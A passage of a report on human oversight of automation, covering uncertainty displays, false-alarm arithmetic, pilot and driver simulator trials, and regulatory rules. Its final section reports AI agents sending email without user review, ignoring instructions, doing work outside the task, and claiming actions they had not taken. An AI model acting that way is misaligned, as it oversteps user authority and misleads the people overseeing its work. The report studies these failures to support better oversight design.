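The overall figure is as well calibrated as the two labels, but it does not help operators tell good advice from bad. An uncertainty display therefore also needs discrimination, meaning that it shows higher confidence when the system is right than when it is wrong.

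High confidence is hard to check because errors are rare. If advice is right 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 50 cases will usually contain between 41 and 49 correct ones, so even a perfectly calibrated system can appear somewhat miscalibrated. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error.

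A system can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident in particular conditions. Suppose an icing aid states 80 per cent confidence in every case, and is right in 95 of 100 cases of wing ice and 65 of 100 cases of tail ice. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time, as stated, but it overstates its accuracy on tail ice by 15 percentage points. Designers should check calibration separately for each important condition, and repeat the check when the software or the conditions change.

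Designers should also check how often operators accept right and wrong advice, not just ask whether they trust the system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In the one that deliberately exposed participants to AI errors, they relied on the system only a little less afterwards, even though their stated trust had fallen further. None of the six formally measured whether people's reliance matched the system's performance.

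### Numbers, words and other forms

The same estimate can take several forms:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "72% likely to be tail ice" | Suggests more precision than the estimate may have |
| Words | "Somewhat confident" | People may disagree about what the words mean |
| Graded alarm | Normal, caution, warning | Hides differences within each grade |
| Trend | A graph of confidence falling over two minutes | Takes time to read |
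| Range | "Limit reached in 5 to 24 minutes" | Operators may look only at the middle |

The range in the last row comes from the water tank with noisy level readings. If the level is 80 per cent, the limit is 92, and the true rate of rise could be between 0.5 and 2.5 points a minute, the water will reach the limit in about 5 to 24 minutes. A single estimate of 8 minutes would not show that the operator may have only 5.

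Research on how best to show uncertainty is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and others in which alarms with an intermediate grade, such as "potentially too high", helped more than on-off alarms. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. People did not use the aid any better when it showed how certain it was, whether as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage.

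In their own experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues used words to show uncertainty. Their 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel, the risk of detection and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle. For about half the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the researchers explained meant 90 and 60 per cent.

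The labels had no overall effect. Students accepted 89 per cent of right recommendations with labels and 88 per cent without, and rejected 72 per cent of wrong ones with labels and 73 per cent without. Their decision times, workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

The students had not ignored the labels, as these averages show:

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
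|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

Students accepted more of the aid's advice, both correct and incorrect, when it was labeled high-confidence. When the label showed lower confidence, they caught more mistakes but also rejected more good advice. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid but did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

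The confidence labels also had little room to improve accuracy. In practice missions without the aid, students had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time. If they had always followed highly confident advice and ignored the rest, they would have been right about 86.5 per cent of the time, assuming their own accuracy did not drop. Judging from the published averages, they actually scored about 84 per cent without labels and 85 per cent with them. An uncertainty display can help more when the operator can do much better than the system in the cases flagged as uncertain. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots may have been in that position, because they could feel whether the aircraft was responding.

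The same students also did half the missions with a fuller view of how the aid had reached its recommendation. This made them faster and raised their acceptance of right advice from about 86 to 91 per cent, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Similarly, the better record displays for AI agents saved time without helping people catch more errors.

### Uncertainty displays in cars

Drivers in an automated car are often doing something else, so a display competes with both that activity and the road for their attention. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple design in a driving simulator with drivers who had other tasks to do. In unclear situations, some drivers saw a symbol of an uncertain face on the instrument panel. When the automation failed, they kept a longer time to collision (the time left before a crash if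 nothing changes) than drivers without the symbol. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more and found it more acceptable.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) used a display with more levels in *Automation Transparency*. An animated heart beat faster as fog thickened, rising from 50 to 140 beats a minute, and the display flashed red for half a second at each increase. Thirty-four people, some with the display and some without, sat in an automated car for 20 minutes at 70 miles an hour while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Near the end, the automation failed in thick fog behind a stopped vehicle, with another car passing on the right. The car alerted the driver to take over when a collision was 7 seconds away.

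| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Drivers with the display had more margin and swerved less, and both differences were statistically significant. They did not clearly react sooner, as that difference was not significant. They also answered more questions correctly when the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the surrounding traffic. As the fog thickened, they looked at the road more and worked less on the tablet, while the other drivers hardly changed their behaviour.

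The display also had drawbacks. Its users reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. They spent about 12 per cent of their viewing time on the display before the takeover, and completed fewer search tasks than the other group even when the road was clear. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Large and others in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. Kunze's team suggests displays that drivers can notice without looking straight at them.

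An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013) had a different result. Its display used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but still took over faster. Whether a display frees or uses up a driver's attention may therefore depend on its design and on what else the driver is doing.

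Kunze and colleagues' scenario favoured the display because the heart rate it showed had been at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the failure, which gave drivers plenty of warning. The experiment tested only one kind of uncertainty, caused by fog that drivers could see for themselves. A real car may become uncertain because of something the driver can't see or doesn't recognise as a problem, such as a dirty sensor or an unusual road layout. A display would be more valuable in those cases, but it would also be harder for the car to estimate its uncertainty.

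Passengers who cannot take over may not need the same things from a display as operators do. *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles* found that passengers' feelings of certainty and uncertainty are not exact opposites. An explanation that reduces their doubts may not make them equally sure that the car is safe, so a trial should measure both.

### Showing a cue only when it may help

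One way to reduce the monitoring is to show nothing until the operator seems to trust the system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tried this with 70 people who inspected roads for potholes in an online drone simulator. Participants could inspect each place themselves or rely on the drone. When a person's choices suggested misplaced trust, the software showed a simple cue. The cue helped people whether they relied on the drone too much or too little.

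This approach reduces clutter, but it depends on the software accurately estimating whether the person or the drone would do better at the next inspection. If the software overestimates the drone's performance, the cue will lead people to rely on the drone when they shouldn't.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

Any display that appears only sometimes acts as an alarm, and alarms about rare events are mostly false even when the detector is good. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 contains a hazard. The detector catches 95 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases. In 100,000 cases there are:

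- 100 hazards, of which the detector catches 95
- 99,900 safe cases, of which 4,995 set off an alarm

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9 per cent. As a formula, with `h` for the hazard rate, `d` for the detection rate and `f` for the false-alarm rate:

`share of alarms that are real = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)`

The result depends much more on the false-alarm rate and the rarity of the hazard than on the detection rate:

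| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| Detector catches every hazard | 2.0% |
| False alarms in 0.5% of safe cases | 16% |
| False alarms in 0.1% of safe cases | 49% |
| Hazard in 1 case in 10 | 68% |

A designer who tests the detector on cases of which one in ten is dangerous will see mostly real alarms. In service, where dangerous cases are rarer, operators who meet about 53 false alarms for every real one are likely to start ignoring them. This can happen even when alarms come slowly, though an alarm flood adds the problem of volume.

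The absence of an alarm is more informative here than an alarm. Only 5 of the 94,910 cases without an alarm (about 1 in 19,000) contain a hazard. The alarm should be worded as a reason to check, such as "possible ice", because "ice detected" would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if checking is cheap. Suppose a review costs 10, an error that gets through costs 1,000, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they look for. If `p` is the probability of an error, a review pays when:

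`p × 0.8 × 1,000 > 10`

This gives a threshold of 1.25 per cent. The alarms above are real 1.9 per cent of the time, so if each missed hazard also costs 1,000, every alarm is worth checking. Without the alarm, the chance of a hazard in a given case is only 0.1 per cent, and checking everything would cost far more than it saved.

But the margin is small. If false alarms make reviewers careless and they catch less than about 54 per cent of the hazards, checking is no longer worthwhile. Users of the web-browsing agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study caught wrong answers at almost exactly that rate. Reviewers may also overturn right answers. If they do so for one right answer in 100, at the same cost of 1,000, the threshold for a review doubles to about 2.5 per cent.

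A graded alarm can direct the effort better. Suppose a stricter setting picks out 60 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the false ones. Each of these 160 alarms has a 37.5 per cent chance of being real and deserves an immediate check. Each of the other 4,930 has a 0.7 per cent chance, below the threshold of 1.25 per cent. Skipping them saves 49,300 in reviews but allows 28,000 in losses that reviews would have prevented. It also leaves 35 detected hazards unchecked, which would be hard to defend if the cost of 1,000 stood for serious injuries.

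The threshold also determines how precise the display must be. With these costs, an operator would need to review advice with either of Tatasciore and colleagues' labels, since even "highly confident" advice was wrong 10 per cent of the time. To be useful, the display would have to separate cases that are 98 per cent likely to be right from those that are 99.5 per cent likely. It would also have to be well calibrated in this range. If a system states 99.5 per cent confidence but is right only 95 per cent of the time, an operator who follows the threshold will skip the review and lose 30 on average each time.

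### How people read a language model's confidence

A developer can estimate a language model's confidence in at least three ways. One is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers as it writes. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A third is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

Each method has weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice test after initial training, but much less well after the further training that prepared it for users. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, for models trained with human feedback, percentages stated in words were often better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. Comparing repeated answers measures consistency, so it misses errors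 the model makes every time. These results come from old models, so developers need to check the current model on their own task.

A well-calibrated estimate helps only if it reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

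The researchers then reworded the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. People's estimates of the model's accuracy moved closer to the true figure, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This suggests that much of the problem came from the usual wording, which left out doubt that the developer could have measured.

The choice of words matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers with either wording.

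Steyvers, Belem and Smyth later tried to train models to express confidence better, in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). The training improved both calibration and discrimination, including in subjects outside the training. But learning to rate its confidence in a single answer did not make a model better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, unless the training included both tasks. Developers should therefore test confidence in the form they plan to use.

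### Doubt that disappears between AI components

In systems made of several AI components, an answer often goes to another program instead of a person. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that signs of uncertainty tend to disappear when one component passes a result to the next. They call this "confidence laundering" because an uncertain decision ends up looking reliable. This differs from the weakened constraints that Sun and colleagues found in written handoffs, because here the result itself can be passed on intact.

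Suppose a component has to choose a web search from three possibilities. These two cases lead to the same choice:

| | Search A | Search B | Search C | What the next component receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice | 95% | 3% | 2% | Search A |
| Near tie | 36% | 34% | 30% | Search A |

Given only "Search A", the next component cannot distinguish the two cases. It can estimate the risk itself, but its estimate must be the same in both cases because the input is the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that components should pass on some record of the uncertainty with the result.

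The reasoning is sound if the next component has only the result. In practice, it may also see the original question or the search results, or be able to run another search, and could discover the problem that way. Passing on only the result loses information, but it takes an experiment to find out how much this matters and what the best remedy is.

Shi and colleagues favour passing on part of the first model's internal state, the numbers it computes while working, because a single score doesn't show why the model is unsure. They tested this with 600 questions that required combining several facts. Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The more the answers differed in meaning, the more uncertain the researchers considered the model to be. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain cases from different kinds of handoff:

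| Passed on with the answer | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The ranking score is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen uncertain case as more uncertain than a randomly chosen steady one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Internal state did best on both measures, and words did clearly better than a single score.

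The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks because about 79 per cent of the questions were highly uncertain by Shi and colleagues' strict definition. If the test used the same definition and mix of questions, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been right 79 per cent of the time, more often than the first two handoffs and about as often as the description in words. Always giving the same answer would not earn a high ranking score.

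The experiment was also too narrow to fully support the argument. The second program predicted whether the first model's answers would vary, not whether they were wrong, and it did not have to decide whether to search again, ask a person or stop. Shi and colleagues separately report that several language models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but they do not explain how they tested this, so their report adds little evidence.

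Shi and colleagues acknowledge that internal states also have practical drawbacks. The developer needs access to the inside of the first model, the second model must be able to use the states it receives, and people cannot read them. On present evidence, a short description is better for work that a person supervises. In the near tie above, the first component could pass on "Search A, narrowly preferred to B; the question may refer to either of two people". An operator would know what to check from that message, but not from a confidence score of 36 per cent.

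## Testing the system with its operators

A designer has to watch operators use the system to learn whether they would check the right thing in time. In a useful trial, people like the eventual users work with the system or a simulator, and something goes wrong without warning. The designer records who noticed the problem, when, from what cue, and whether enough time remained to recover.

### Choosing events and participants

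An hour of realistic simulation may be uneventful. For their experiment with 20 airline pilots, Sarter and Woods started from problems that pilots had reported in a survey or shown in training. They and a flight instructor then chose events that would bring out those problems on a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. For example, to test whether pilots knew which thrust setting the autothrottle was following, the instructor moved a marker on the engine display to a different value from the one in the flight computer.

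Accidents and design analyses can supply events in the same way:

| Known precursor | Event in the test | What the operator has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines flight 1951 | The left altimeter reads minus 8 feet while the right autopilot flies the approach | The speed does not stop falling |
| China Airlines flight 006 | An engine loses thrust while the autopilot holds the wings level | The autopilot has little roll control left |
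| Three Mile Island | A valve stays open after the signal to close | Water is still escaping |
| An error trace from model checking | The autopilot changes mode just before the pilot turns a control | The altitude capture is no longer armed |

The last kind of event depends on exact timing and might never occur in a few hours of simulated flying, so the simulator should trigger the mode change itself.

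Participants should have the same range of experience as the people who will use the system. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, 14 pilots had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training on it. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage the mode that would use a new target they had entered. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. A trial with experienced pilots alone could easily have missed this problem. The system's designers make poor participants because they know what it will do.

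Testing only routine work would also have given a misleadingly good result. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven harder tasks and questions.

### Measuring whether there was time to recover

A count of operators who noticed a problem includes those who noticed too late. Before the test, the designer therefore needs to work out the last moment when the right action would still succeed.

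In the water tank with the 92 per cent limit, suppose the outlet sticks shut when the level is 80 per cent, and the level rises by 1.5 points a minute. It will reach the limit after 8 minutes, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close, so the operator has to act within 6. An alarm sounds at 84.5 per cent, after 3 minutes. Three invented operators might produce these results:

| Operator | Noticed after | Cue | Acted after | Time to spare |
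|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 minutes | Rising trend on the display | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 3 minutes | Alarm | 5.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| C | 3 minutes | Alarm | 7 minutes | None: 1 minute late |

All three operators noticed the problem, with an average of 50 seconds to spare, but operator C still let the tank exceed its limit. Only operator A noticed from the display, so the other two might not notice at all if the alarm failed. Operators B and C noticed the alarm at the same time, but C took longer to decide what to do, which suggests that helping operators diagnose the problem would be more useful than making the alarm louder.

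Some trials don't record how long operators take to notice a failure. In one such trial, Sarter and Woods switched off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet, which removed its indicator and the flight director bars from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Without measured detection times, the experiment can't show how many pilots would have noticed in time.

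### Simulator studies of mode awareness

Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods's first experiment tested this partly by asking pilots questions during quiet periods of the flight. Only five of the 20 pilots correctly predicted both main mode labels that would appear during takeoff. The pilots also described what they would do to abort a takeoff, but a pilot who describes this wrongly might still do it correctly, or vice versa.

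Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, moved to a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, a more highly automated aircraft, after collecting A320 pilots' own accounts of surprises. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in the simulator, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggest that the aircraft's greater autonomy and the closer links between its systems may be the reason. The result counts against the hope that more advanced automation alone would remove the problem.

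*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a third experiment, which recorded where pilots were looking. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. An experimenter played the other pilot, and air traffic instructions came from another room. The events included a late runway change, a new cruising altitude and the loss of the glideslope. The experimenters also made some mode labels false to see whether pilots would notice. After the flight, pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

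Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes how the 20 pilots responded when the aircraft was cruising in the wrong mode and would not begin its programmed descent. Four made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing. The other seven apparently did not look at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had not descended.

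A more noticeable label might help the seven who didn't look at it, but it would do little for the nine who did. Those nine needed to learn what the label meant for the flight, either from training or from a display that showed the aircraft would stay level.

A trial that relied on eye tracking alone would have counted those nine pilots as aware. Mumaw and Billman also caution that a pilot's mind may wander while their eyes stay on an instrument, and that people can miss something unexpected in plain view. They add that eye tracking can miss awareness too, because a pilot may notice a moving speed scale in peripheral vision.

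Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining several measures to find out where performance broke down:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Whether the operator looked at the cue | Looking does not guarantee understanding |
| Remarks to a colleague | What the operator noticed and how he or she explained it | Operators don't mention everything |
| Questions during the task | What the operator knows at that moment | May interrupt the work or give away the problem |
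| Questions afterwards | How the operator understood the event | Depends on memory |
| Actions and their results | Whether the operator dealt with the problem | A right action may have a wrong reason |

They consider appropriate actions perhaps the best single measure, since an operator who takes the right action has probably noticed and understood the problem. There are exceptions, such as the pilot in Sarter and Woods's first experiment who was only following procedure. That pilot would have passed a test based on actions, but might have struggled in a situation the procedure did not cover.

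### The first failure

Participants who have just dealt with one failure expect another. They watch more closely and have a response ready, so later trials make operators look better prepared than they would be at work. Suppose 20 operators each face five failures. Eight operators miss the first failure, and only one operator misses each later failure. The overall miss rate is 12 per cent, but 40 per cent of operators missed the first failure, the only one they had not been alerted to by an earlier failure.

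In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured how much expecting a stall helps pilots recover from it. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator, then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once believing the stall exercises were over.

To prepare this deception, the researchers told the pilots that the second half of the session would be about disorienting illusions, and asked about such illusions in a questionnaire beforehand. Just before the unexpected stall, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments.

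| | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Disconnected the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Controlled the nose well enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All 20 pilots recovered safely both times, but 14 carried out fewer of the four steps when the stall was unexpected, and none carried out more. Some of the delay probably came from looking away rather than from surprise. But these pilots had practised stalls minutes earlier, and pilots who last practised months ago might do worse.

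Landman and colleagues gave half of the pilots the expected stall first and the other half the unexpected one first, and found no significant difference between the groups. A good cover story can therefore restore some of the surprise in a second trial. But a cover story is unlikely to work many times on the same person, and participants in a simulator always know that the experimenters might be planning something.

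The safest plan is to give each operator one critical event, after enough ordinary work that they don't expect it. If operators have to face several, the designer should report the first separately. Experimenters can also make the events harder to predict. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots each flew eight scenarios, two of them normal flights. The pilots also had to respond to spoken numbers whenever an event was due, so the researchers added the same task at uneventful times to keep pilots from using it to predict events.

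The test also has to produce the right kind of reaction. Startle, a physical and emotional response to something sudden and intense, differs from surprise. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a simulated lightning strike was mainly startling, while a display that went blank was mainly surprising. Pilots who reported more startle responded to the numbers more slowly, but the researchers found no separate effect of surprise. They suggest the events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. A quiet mode change may not startle anyone, so a designer who tests only loud failures will learn little about how operators react to it.

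### What a clean result proves

Suppose no operator misses any of the events in a trial. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If operators miss a fraction `p` of such events, and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no misses in `n` trials is

`(1 − p)^n`

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of `p` at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Any higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving the equation gives

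`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

which is close to `3/n` when `n` is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty clean trials therefore still allow a miss rate of about 5 per cent, or one event in 20. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, the designer needs about 300 clean trials.

The formula applies only to the kind of event, operator and working conditions in the trial. If sixty pilots all notice a faulty altimeter in a morning trial, that does not show that they would notice an engine problem, or the same altimeter fault at the end of a night shift.

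It also requires the trials to be independent, and repeated trials with one operator are not. An operator who understands a mode label will probably understand it every time, and one who doesn't may miss it every time. In the extreme case, where each operator always notices the label or always misses it, 60 trials with ten operators provide only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent of operators.

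Real data usually lie between these extremes. A common approximation is

`effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)`

where `m` is the number of trials per operator and `r` is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 29 per cent of the variation in how much pilots' reactions slowed was between pilots, after allowing for the scenario and for reported startle and surprise. If the same share applied to missed events, 60 clean trials would have these meanings:

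| Operators | Trials each | Effective trials | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 38 | 8% |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 12% |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 28% |

The figure of 29 per cent comes from reaction times, and the share for missed events could be quite different. The table also leaves out the first-failure problem, which makes the lower rows look better than they should. Both are reasons to spend a limited budget on more operators rather than more trials with each.

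Two people in the same crew are not independent. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) used eye tracking with Boeing 737 crews and found that both pilots' attention tended to shift together. A designer should therefore count a crew as one trial and not assume that the second pilot will catch what the first one misses.

### Preparing operators for surprise

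If a trial shows that operators respond badly to the unexpected, an obvious remedy is to make their training less predictable. Several of the researchers who ran the stall experiment tested this in 2018 with another 20 airline pilots. They had the pilots practise handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten pilots knew beforehand which failure was coming and practised the same kind several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures, their timing and the wind kept changing.

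Both groups then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. The pilots with unpredictable training used the engines more effectively and found the events easier to understand.

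This is a large difference for about half an hour of practice, though the groups were small and the test came almost immediately afterwards. The two groups did about equally well on another surprise, a falsely low airspeed reading, which had nothing to do with the training. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust rather than made them better at handling surprises in general.

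Attempts to teach a general response, such as a short routine for pilots to follow after any surprise, have had weaker results. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* tested a routine with four steps: calm down, observe the basic flight parameters, outline the problem, and lead by making and carrying out a plan. Some pilots found it too demanding, and it could distract them from flying. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* therefore tested a shorter routine, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", with 13 pilots who learned it and 12 who did not. The shorter routine had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort, though with so few pilots, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

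In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) reported more encouraging results from similar training. Pilots gathered information better after unexpected events, but needed more repetition to make the technique a habit. *Negative transfer of training* compared two styles of stall training and found few significant differences. It warns that entering stalls at their own pace in a simulator may prepare pilots poorly for unexpected ones.

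Mumaw points out that better training can be introduced faster than better cockpit displays, and an airliner built today may fly for decades. He also found that courses concentrated on how to operate the automation and covered too little of why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Teaching this better might have helped the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing.

But training can't supply information that the display leaves out. A pilot could not have learned to predict the autopilot that Rushby analysed, because its behaviour depended on an altitude it never showed. Operators also forget their training, and every new operator needs it, while a repaired design works for everyone. The 2018 experiment suggests that training helps mainly with problems related to those practised, so instructors have to know the likely surprises beforehand. When those surprises are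 known, the designer can often remove their causes instead. Where training is the only practical remedy, the designer should repeat the trial with newly trained operators who have not seen the event before.

### What regulators require

Regulators differ in whether they want evidence from operators or only a design that should let operators do their job:

| Text | What it covers | Tests with operators |
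|---|---|---|
| Rule 25.1302 (FAA and EASA) | Cockpit equipment in large aeroplanes | Not required by the rule itself; guidance lists them as one way to show compliance |
| NUREG-0711 | Control rooms of US nuclear plants | Expected, though the document is guidance rather than law |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Not specified; the system must allow effective human oversight |

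Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, introduced its version of rule 25.1302 in 2007, and the FAA followed in 2013. Under the rule, a manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all tasks connected with the equipment. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the operation, and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

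These requirements deal directly with automation surprises. The regulators' guidance lets manufacturers show compliance through methods such as comparison with an existing design, analysis, simulator evaluations and flight tests. Regulators expect closer examination of features that are new, complex or closely linked to other systems. A manufacturer may therefore need trials with pilots for a new autopilot mode, but not for a familiar switch.

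Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, to review how a plant's designers have dealt with human factors. It calls for "integrated system validation", in which crews operate a realistic simulator of the complete control room through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The participants should represent the plant's real operators and should not include members of the design team, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen because they perform well. Reviewers expect measurements of the plant's behaviour and of the crew's performance, situation awareness and workload. Applicants may propose another method if they justify it.

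Excluding people who took part in earlier evaluations reduces the first-failure problem, but some of it remains if each crew goes through many scenarios. A plant can usually recruit only a few crews, so even if no crew misses anything, the upper bound on the miss rate is still high. The validation is therefore better at finding serious problems than at proving that rare ones are absent.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

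These requirements cover what the system must make possible. Article 9 separately requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. However, neither article requires the test to involve the people who will oversee the system, or sets a number of participants or an acceptable miss rate. A provider could show that the stop button works without measuring how long an overseer takes to realise it is needed.

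## Applying the methods to AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from trained operators of machines with a fixed purpose. AI agents are given open-ended tasks, often by people with no training. To find out what surprises these users, researchers have started having them try an agent, collecting their complaints and sorting through published incidents.

### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, send messages and run commands on the user's computer. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They all did the same five tasks with made-up documents and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

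| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected to review it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder.

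Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the work but would not have authorised the action. They distinguish it from automation surprise, which they treat as confusion about what a system did or why. The two overlap, because a student who expects a preview and doesn't get one has also misjudged what the agent would do. The distinction still matters for design, because a better explanation after the email was sent would not have helped these students, but a pause before sending it would have.

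Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted control over the email because it reached another person and they could not take it back. High stakes alone did not have this effect, since students were relaxed about the file for their graded assignment, but in that task the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about the text, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The study is good evidence that people want a say before an agent contacts someone in their name, but it can't show which feature of the email mattered most.

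### Complaints and incidents

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which an agent carried out a task differently from how its user expected. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and 6,623 failures in all. The researchers sorted these into 23 categories, of which six made up two-thirds of the total:

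| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

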